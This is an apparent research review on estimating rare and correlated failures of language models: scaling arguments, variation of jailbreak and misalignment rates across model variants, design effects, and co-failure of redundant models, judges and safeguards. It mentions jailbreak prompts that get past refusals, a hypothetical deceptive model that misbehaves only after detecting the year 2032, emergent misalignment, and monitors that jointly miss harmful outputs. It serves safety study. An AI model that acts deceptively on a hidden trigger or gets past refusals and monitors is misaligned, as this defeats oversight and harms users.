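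Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove the general result behind the middle column. If the density of the probabilities p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the chance that k outputs contain no event eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) instead of exponentially. Under mild conditions, a curve of this shape also implies a density of that form. They checked the pattern on language models that attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. On each problem, the chance of no correct answer fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems followed a power law. The event in these tests was a correct answer, but the same arithmetic applies when the event is a failure.

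### The argument from scale

Several researchers hold that widespread use makes rare failures practically inevitable. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with non-negligible frequency after release. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) write that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties". This argument applies to a harmful combined failure only if the joint rate is above zero, there are enough trials, the trials are not copies of one another, conditions stay the same, and the combination does harm.

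The joint rate can be zero. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible output some probability, but software often discards the least likely tokens before sampling, and permissions can rule out an action and every combination that includes it. A positive rate can also be too small to matter. Most of GPT-2 Small's 10^47 possible ten-token outputs would not appear in a trillion runs.

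A clean record doesn't establish that a rate is zero, though. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that testers may fail to find any catastrophic input even when their search has a small probability of producing one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found safety failures in every model it tested. In its first phase, the failure rate was still about 5% at a sampling temperature of zero, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens. These were common single failures, so they provide little evidence about a combination of three failures that occurs once in a billion trials. Anyone claiming that the joint rate is zero needs to identify a mechanism that prevents the combination. Without one, the rate is unknown, and the argument that a combined failure is likely over n trials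 still needs some reason to think that the rate isn't far below 1/n.

A combined failure is likely only if enough trials give the combination a chance to occur. NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* reports that one Google model processed over 100 trillion tokens within two weeks of its launch. That is about 100,000 times the billion or so tokens that Dorman and colleagues generated for their experiments. If each request used 10,000 tokens, there would be ten billion requests, and a failure with a joint rate of one in a billion would be expected about ten times. But if only one request in 1,000 lets an agent delete files, and the rate applies only to those requests, the expected number is 0.01. If the failure also required another independent property with a probability of 0.1%, the expected number would fall to 0.00001.

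Very low calculated rates of combined failure usually rest on an assumption of independence that may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examine this problem for global catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable*. A tiny calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a developer calculates a joint rate of one in a billion per output, but there is a 1% chance that a common cause makes the true rate 12.5 in a million. The chance of a combined failure in a million outputs is then about 1.1%, rather than 0.1%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

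Many trials may also be near copies of one another. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) notes that correlation between repeated samples can leave fewer effective independent attempts than samples. Even testing different models may add little new information. On one question in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models gave a wrong answer that involved a contradiction, and 33 of those answers were also high-risk errors.

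Copying outputs lowers the chance of seeing any failure but leaves the expected number of failures unchanged. Suppose a million outputs consist of 1,000 groups of 1,000 identical outputs, and each output has a one-in-a-million chance of a combined failure. The chance of at least one combined failure is 0.1%, compared with 63% for independent outputs, but any failure that occurs is repeated 1,000 times. So a large number of correlated trials doesn't necessarily make a failure nearly certain, but a failure that does occur may be harder to recover from because it happens many times.

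The requirement that deployment most obviously violates is that conditions stay the same, since developers repair faults and replace models. Suppose a deployment starts with 0.1 expected combined failures a month and repairs halve that number every month. The total over all future months is only 0.2, so the chance of ever seeing one is 18%. If use also doubles every month, the expected number stays at 0.1 a month and the chance of seeing at least one reaches 95% after 30 months. Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the fault, so developers are slow to repair a combined failure that includes a missed alarm and a false report.

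Conditions can also change for the worse. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of earlier trials would reveal its failure rate after that date. Even if only one request in 10,000 arrives under conditions that make a failure a million times as common, the overall rate rises about a hundredfold. Changing conditions therefore make any precise forecast from the formula unreliable, but they don't generally make the formula overestimate the chance of a combined failure.

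Most combinations of rare properties are probably harmless. If only 50 of the 9,880 triples are harmful, the expected number of harmful triples in a million outputs falls from about 10 to 0.05, and a 95% chance of at least one requires 60 million outputs. Failure counts also depend on the definition of failure. In the study of accelerated prompt stress testing, broader definitions that included gibberish or non-refusals changed how the models compared with one another.

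Severity ratings can narrow the count to the cases that matter. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which used a language model as a judge, estimated that the two worst models in its comparison would make 53,000 to 63,000 catastrophic errors per million queries, and two of the best about 3,000. But to identify dangerous combinations, the whole combination has to be rated, not just each error, because a wrong deletion and a false report can do far more damage together than separately.

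## How much failures differ between variants of one model

A safety test usually covers one variant of a model, but people rely on the result for others, such as the next training run or a customer's fine-tuned copy. Relying on it is reasonable only if the variants fail in much the same way. Several recent studies have checked whether they do by changing the training seed, the fine-tuning data or the weights themselves.

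### Repeating the training run

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues asked whether a second training run on the same data would produce a model that fails on the same inputs. Their 150 models have 1 billion parameters each and come from 25 data recipes (different selections of pretraining text). Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds, and each run has two versions whose safety training differs only in the order of the examples.

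They then drew 20 outputs from every model for each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are inputs meant to get past a model's refusals. The share of outputs that were not refusals estimates the elicitation probability for that prompt. If two models' shares are highly correlated across the prompts, the same prompts tend to get past both. The correlations below are corrected for the noise from drawing only 20 outputs.

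| What two models have in common | Correlation | Chance that a prompt which gets past one model at least nine times in ten does the same to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 | 75% |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 61% |
| Different data recipe and pretraining run | 0.779 | 59% |

Changing the pretraining run causes most of the drop in correlation, and changing the data as well adds little. Reusing the seed barely raises the correlation. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its own seed on their own machines, the correlation was only 0.844, because tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic can make training produce a different model.

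The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails overall. It accounts for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, and the recipe's share has a 95% interval of 12% to 70%. A single model's average typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differ from one another. Testing three base models instead of one reduces this difference to 1.99 points.

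These results are reassuring for a developer who repeats only the post-training with the same data, and less so for one who pretrains a new model and hopes that an earlier list of dangerous prompts still applies. But the models are tiny by current standards. For the one data recipe that the researchers tested at several sizes, the gap between the first two correlations was 0.171 at 1 billion parameters and slightly over 0.2 at 150 million and 300 million, which is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. All 150 models also share an architecture and post-training data, so the figures don't show how far models from different developers fail on the same inputs. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, putting the average non-refusal rate at 53% when an audit put it at 28%, although human labels for four of the models confirmed that a new pretraining run lowers the correlation.

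### Fine-tuning seeds and data

Most companies that adapt a model fine-tune one that somebody else trained. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related content. They repeated each run with five seeds, then gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

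Fine-tuning made every model considerably more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme comparison, a model trained with one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and a model trained with another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference is probably sampling noise, since repeated tests of a single copy also gave different scores. Harmfulness stayed much lower when the researchers replaced the human-written answers in the fine-tuning data with answers that Llama had generated itself.

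Copies of a model fine-tuned on different data can change in opposite directions. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with the original models. In many categories of misbehaviour, the standard deviation of the change was larger than the average change. A developer therefore could not tell from the average whether a particular copy had become safer or more dangerous.

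Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first observed it in GPT-4o, which expressed a willingness to harm people after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 open models. For each model, they used two seeds, and for each seed they trained one copy on insecure code and one on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the other on a test of 240 prompts.

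Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both seeds. Three others were misaligned with only one seed, but this yes-or-no classification exaggerates the difference between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, and it was classed as misaligned only with the second because only the larger difference was statistically significant. Two seeds are also too few to rule out a fault. If a fault appears with one seed in five, it will be absent from both seeds 64% of the time.

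Misalignment also depends on when training stops. In five of the seven misaligned cases, a copy saved earlier in the same run had already learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Both of the consistently misaligned models have over 200 billion parameters, so seed studies on small models could miss this kind of variation.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether the models became less truthful. Of the 24 combinations of model and seed, seven were misaligned and 13 were less truthful. Fifteen had at least one of these problems but only five had both, and they call the two problems partially independent. If the problems were fully independent, we would expect about four combinations to have both. With so few cases, five is compatible with independence and also with a fairly strong link.

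### Which behaviours change together

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide more data on this. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making things up), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, which gave them 104 variants, and tested each on subjects outside its fine-tuning data. For a behaviour with rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, they report

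Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible.

A single pattern, in which all eight behaviours increase together, accounts for 77.5% of the variance in Δ. The effective number of dimensions is 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the share of the variance that pattern i accounts for. Here it is 1.63. It would be eight if the behaviours were unrelated and equally variable, and one if they were perfectly correlated. Deception and CBRN risk follow the common pattern least closely, and each dominates a separate, smaller pattern.

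Variants that look the same overall can still differ greatly in specific behaviours. Researchers often summarise misalignment as the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of variants with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the Δ for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest of these differences was usually in deception.

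The common pattern is weaker evidence about variants of one model than it first appears. The analysis subtracts the average for each fine-tuning dataset, so much of the remaining variation is between the eight original models. Fine-tuning made Ministral-3-14B considerably worse on every behaviour and left Qwen3.8-27B practically unchanged on all of them. The data therefore show that models easily harmed by fine-tuning tend to get worse in many ways at once. It is less clear whether the same is true of differently fine-tuned copies of a single model, and each combination of model and dataset had only one seed.

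These are also marginal rates, since the benchmark uses separate test items for each behaviour and doesn't count outputs that show two of them. But marginal rates that rise together across variants do raise the average joint rate. Let a_v and b_v be the rates of two faults in variant v. Even if the faults are independent within every variant, the joint rate averaged over variants is

average of a_v × b_v = (average of a_v) × (average of b_v) + Cov(a_v, b_v).

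Suppose one variant in ten commits each of two faults in 1% of its outputs, and the others commit each in 0.01%. Each fault then has an average rate of 0.109%, and multiplying the two averages gives about 1.2 combined failures per million outputs. The true joint rate is about 10 per million, and the bad tenth of the variants produces 99.9% of the combined failures. Being a bad variant is a common cause of both faults, like the hidden condition in the coding-agent example, but it persists across all of that variant's tasks.

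### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers from a normal distribution to a model's weights and measured what share of the resulting variants beat the original at some task. They call this share the solution density:

δ(m) = P(s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m),

where θ stands for the original weights, ε for the random changes, s for the score on the task and m for the required improvement. In the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with model size. The title refers to the idea that a large model sits in a thicket of nearby variants that are good at particular tasks.

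To measure how specialised the variants are, they ranked 500 of them on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. They then calculated the spectral discordance,

D = 1 − the average correlation between the rankings for two different tasks.

D is zero if the variants rank in the same order on every task, and one if the rankings are unrelated on average. D also increased with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the variants are specialists, which improve on one task while getting worse at others. A value near one supports the weaker claim that a variant's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on the others. Only a value above one would mean that variants that do well on one task usually do badly on another. Noisy test scores also push D towards one, because they weaken every correlation.

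The practical result was a method called RandOpt, which creates up to 5,000 random variants, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. It mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. Some of the improvement over the original model came from formatting rather than better reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model gained 19.0 percentage points of accuracy by putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems that the original model got wrong.

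Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, later obtained similar gains without changing the weights. For each "variant", they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to the model's score for that token at every step. They then selected variants and took a vote as before. They also tried ordinary random sampling with a vote and no selection. The results below are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

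| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, always choosing the most probable token | 63.3% |
| Random changes to all weights, selection and voting | 74.7% |
| Ordinary sampling and voting | 77.7% |
| Random changes to token scores, selection and voting | 81.3% |

On strong models, then, varied outputs and a vote explain most of the gain. Selection matters more on weak models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on an arithmetic puzzle, sampling and voting reached at most 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for RandOpt. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure in the weights near a trained model, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. Their reply undermines the argument that RandOpt's success shows a thicket of experts, but it does not refute the measured solution densities. However, a variant can count towards the density just by formatting its answers better.

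*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers another explanation, that random changes bring out abilities the original model already has. In its experiments, adding one vector to each layer, the same for every input, raised accuracy on 17 tasks as much as a standard fine-tuning method did. If such a small change can bring out a dormant skill, it could presumably bring out a dormant fault too, but all three papers measured only useful abilities.

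The experiment with token scores shows why it matters how a test divides its outputs among variants. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for every token of every output, but a variant keeps the same changes throughout, so any change that makes a failure more likely does so in all of that variant's outputs.

### More outputs or more variants

Suppose a test draws m outputs from each of k variants, or n = km outputs in all, with a new random input for each. Let p be the average failure rate and p_v the rate of variant v. A single output, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Two outputs from the same variant share the same p_v, so their covariance is Var(p_v). Dividing this by σ² gives the intraclass correlation,

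ρ = Var(p_v) / (p(1 − p)),

which is the share of the total variance that lies between variants.

The number of failures from one variant is a sum of m outputs. Its variance consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, or mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Adding up k independent variants and dividing by n² gives the variance of the estimated failure rate:

Var(estimate) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With n independent outputs, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the statistician Leslie Kish developed it for surveys that question people in clusters. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

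If ρ is 0.1, a test of 10,000 outputs from 10 variants has a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. It estimates the average rate about as precisely as 99 independent outputs would. A million outputs from each variant would not help, because the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, which is 100 here. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows how quickly the returns diminish. To match n₀ independent outputs with outputs from a single variant takes

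n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

of them. At ρ = 0.1, it takes 81 outputs to match nine independent ones and 891 to match 9.9, and no number is enough to match ten.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example of this ceiling. Language models rated the same items ten times each, and on one benchmark, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

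The value of ρ between variants is often much lower than 0.1. Chang and colleagues found a typical error of 3.44 points and an average non-refusal rate of 53%, which implies a ρ of about 0.005 for models from the same data recipe. At that value, 10,000 outputs from ten variants give about as much information as 1,700 independent outputs. But a low ρ can still matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on test questions from 14 subjects, with about 859 questions each. For one pair, the intraclass correlation was at most 0.036, yet the design effect was 31.5.

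A low ρ is even less reassuring when failures are rare. In the earlier example with one bad variant in ten, the combined-failure rate is 10,000 times as high in the bad variants as in the others, but ρ for combined failures is only about 0.00009. Ten million outputs from ten variants would still estimate the combined-failure rate only about as precisely as 110,000 independent outputs. There is also a 35% chance that none of the ten variants would be bad.

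The design effect describes how precise an average is, but it may not show how likely a test is to miss a fault entirely. Suppose 1% of variants fail in half their outputs and the rest never fail. A test of ten variants has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of including no faulty one, in which case it finds nothing however many outputs it draws. If it does include a faulty one, ten outputs from that variant reveal the fault 99.9% of the time. The table shows the results of spreading 10,000 outputs over different numbers of variants.

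| Variants | Outputs from each | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.005 | Chance of missing a fault that makes 1% of variants fail half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 196 | 99% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 | 1,668 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 917 | 6,689 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 | 9,569 | Under 0.01% |

Testing 299 variants with ten outputs each gives a 95% chance of finding the fault. This takes 2,990 outputs, less than a third as many as the test with ten variants, which will probably miss the fault.

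*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns against treating the effective sample size as a real count of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which failure rates follow a beta distribution. The fault above has an average rate of 0.5% and a ρ of about 0.5. If failure rates followed a beta distribution with the same average and ρ, a test of ten variants with 1,000 outputs each would have a 69% chance of finding no failures, compared with 90% for the fault above. Under the beta distribution, many variants have a small failure rate rather than none, so additional outputs from each variant keep slightly improving the chance of finding a failure. Choosing between the two distributions requires some knowledge of how faults arise, such as whether a few variants were trained on one bad dataset.

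Cost also affects the choice. Suppose creating a variant costs as much as generating C outputs. For a given budget, the most precise estimate of the average failure rate comes from drawing about

m = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ)

outputs from each variant. If a fine-tuning run costs as much as 1,000 outputs, that is about 95 outputs per variant at ρ = 0.1 and about 450 at ρ = 0.005. Random changes to the weights are nearly free. If C is 1 and ρ is 0.1, three outputs per variant are enough. But such variants are a cheap substitute only if they fail in the same ways as the fine-tuned models that people will actually use.

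All of this applies to claims about a whole population of variants, such as every copy that customers might fine-tune. A company that already has the only variant it will deploy should draw all its test outputs from that variant. Its 10,000 outputs on independently drawn inputs then count as 10,000 trials, unless the company picked the variant because it did best in the same test.

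## When several models or safeguards fail on the same input

Developers can guard against one model's failure by taking a vote among several models or by having one model check another's work. How much this helps depends on the co-failure rate, the fraction of inputs on which every model or safeguard in the set fails. Software engineers have studied this problem for decades through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output.

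### Why programs written separately fail together

The original case for N-version programming assumed that programs by different teams would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is practically never true, even if the teams have no contact at all. Let the difficulty θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, when the program is a random choice from all those that programmers might write. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

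P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure rates, which would be the probability that both programs fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. A difficult input is therefore a common cause of failure in both programs, just as a bad variant was a common cause of two faults in the previous section.

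Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. The other four cause a randomly chosen program to fail with probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. On average, a program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

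The value of extra programs also depends on how the system uses them. If either of two programs can shut down a reactor, the system fails only when both do, and the second program reduces the failure rate from 0.58% to 0.37%. But in the same example, a majority vote among three programs would fail on 0.63% of inputs, slightly more than a single program. Nearly all the failures come from two inputs that most programs get wrong, and on those a vote makes the wrong answer more likely.

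Littlewood and Miller (1989) replied that developers can do better by deliberately using different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for one program from method A and one from method B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs involve geometry and half dates. Programs from method A fail on 2% of the geometry inputs and never on dates, while programs from method B fail on 2% of the date inputs and never on geometry. Each program fails on 1% of all inputs, but a program from method A and one from method B never fail together. Two programs from method A would both fail on 0.02% of inputs, twice what independence predicts.

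Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. But they expect the difficult inputs to differ somewhat between methods, and this is enough to make a mixed pair better on average than a pair from one method if the methods are equally good. If method B is much less reliable than method A, two programs from method A may be the better choice. The effect of mixing methods is less predictable for majority votes, and it can even make a vote among three programs worse.

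### Experiments with students and coding agents

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

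Having students at two universities write the programs gave little protection against shared mistakes, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. However, programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests.

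Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than independence predicts. They advised against using them where a failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available, but they did not reject the method altogether. Littlewood and colleagues note that, in the same data, majority votes among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some sets of three were still less reliable than some single programs.

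In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess looks modest only because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected number. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected.

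One geometrical mistake was especially common. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs from different agent systems and in all three languages contained this mistake.

Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 sets of three programs, a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from protection against picking the one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. No set failed more than 419 times, the same as the number of joint failures among the Rust programs, so votes presumably failed mostly when two of the three programs shared the geometrical mistake.

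Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) and found the same pattern. The number of problems matters because a single specification might be unusually prone to shared mistakes. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than independence predicts. The figure was 72% for edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have given.

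When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, so varying the prompt is a poor substitute for using different models. But using a better model can matter more than using a variety of models. Sets from one model were more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94, presumably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed an initial filter.

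### The limit on voting and routing

Pairwise comparisons like these do not determine how often a large set of models all fail on the same input. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 questions. All 67 models got the same 17 questions wrong, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. With so few co-failures, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

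For comparison, Chen predicted the co-failure rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using a Gaussian copula. This treats each model as having a normally distributed score on every question and making an error when the score passes a cut-off. Fitting a separate correlation for every pair gave a predicted rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. Using one average correlation for all pairs gave 2.1%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times that (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4 times).

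An earlier version of the analysis overstated the gap between the observed and predicted co-failure rates, putting it at 32 times. It used the average correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results, 0.53, as the correlation between their underlying scores. Reducing scores to right or wrong discards information and weakens their correlation, so the scores must be more strongly correlated than the results. The correct input is the tetrachoric correlation, which averaged 0.78. This is the correlation that two normal scores would need to produce the observed rate of joint errors. Using 0.53 instead gave a predicted co-failure rate of only 0.16%, compared with the observed 5.2%.

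Chen attributes the remaining gap to questions that every model gets wrong. As more models are added, the Gaussian prediction keeps falling towards zero, but the true co-failure rate cannot fall below the share of these questions. In random subsets of the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted co-failure rose from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for all 67. Tail dependence alone does not seem to explain the gap, because a copula that includes it still predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.6%.

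Wrong answer keys could also explain some of the shared failures, because every model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If five of the 17 questions had faulty keys, removing them would lower the co-failure rate to 3.7%. More data would help, as would checking the 17 questions by hand.

The same study measured co-failure on other tests, some of them with fewer models.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
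|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The last two rows use questions from the same set, and the 79 free-response questions had no co-failures in multiple-choice form. Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong would be about one in three million. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a set of models look much safer than they would be in work where nobody supplies the options.

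The co-failure rate, which Chen calls β, limits what many ways of combining models can achieve. A router sends each question to one model, a vote picks the most common answer, and a cascade consults a stronger model when a cheaper one seems unsure. All three return an answer that one of the models gave. When every model is wrong there is no correct answer to return, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. The largest possible gain over the best single model is

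P(the best model is wrong) − β.

On MATH-500, the best model was wrong on 16.4% of the questions. Perfect routing, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, would improve on that by at most 11.2 percentage points, because every model was wrong on the other 5.2% of questions. This limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer from the models' partial work or passes the question to a person.

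Real routers fell far short of the limit. On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, perfect routing would have gained 4.4 points. One trained router achieved 9% of that gain, with an interval that included zero. Two others did worse than the best single model. A language model asked to choose the most suitable model for each question chose the same one every time. On a harder set, majority votes among three models were on average ten points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

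### Judges and safeguards with the same weaknesses

A similar limit applies to safeguards. If every monitor misses a harmful output, no rule that requires at least one alarm can stop it. The co-failure rate on harmful outputs is therefore the lowest miss rate any such rule can achieve.

Language models often judge other models' answers, and several judges may approve a wrong answer because they share a misconception. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such dependence among 18 models from six families. For each pair, they estimated the difficulty of every question from the other 16 models' results, calculated how often both models should fail at that difficulty, and measured how far actual joint failures exceeded that rate. They gave more weight to joint failures on easy questions. This method removes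 the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, so any excess points to a weakness that the two models share beyond ordinary difficulty. A second measure recorded how often both chose the same wrong option, adjusting for how often other models chose it.

Both measures correlated with judges' tendency to endorse too many answers, at about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and about 0.45 on MATH-500. Kuai and colleagues then gave less weight to judges that depended on one another or on the model under evaluation, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote. But their weights also favour more accurate judges, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing dependence.

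The problem also arises when one model writes code and another checks it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. Suppose the builder introduces a flaw in 1% of tasks, and the checker misses 5% of planted flaws but 20% of the builder's. The ratio is 4, and flaws escape in 0.2% of tasks instead of the 0.05% that a test with planted flaws would suggest. Ghanem argues that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover, but they cannot catch a mistake in the specification itself. The article's broader hypothesis, that models which build, defend and attack software will fail together if they have a common origin, is still untested.

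There is even less evidence on whether methods for making AI systems safe share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, debate between AI systems, and changes to a model's internal representations. They asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of a safer system. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure conditions but also differ considerably. The analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't show how likely the conditions are or how often the techniques would fail together.

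Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail together with probability one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 0.1 if they always fail on the same inputs. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would raise the probability from one in ten billion to at least 1%.

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual failure conditions, even if they are less reliable individually. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

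### What diversity achieves

Littlewood and colleagues point out that where one working program is enough to prevent a failure, replacing one of two identical copies with a different program can't make the system worse. Even if the average benefit is modest, the change may greatly improve protection against an unusually bad program. In their hypothetical example, a second program halves the average failure probability, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but reduces the failure probability that a developer can promise with 99% confidence tenfold, from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

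Using different AI models also helps if their quality is similar. Chen compared a vote among three different models of similar accuracy with a vote among three answers from the best of them. The mixed-model vote was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how the data were split. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

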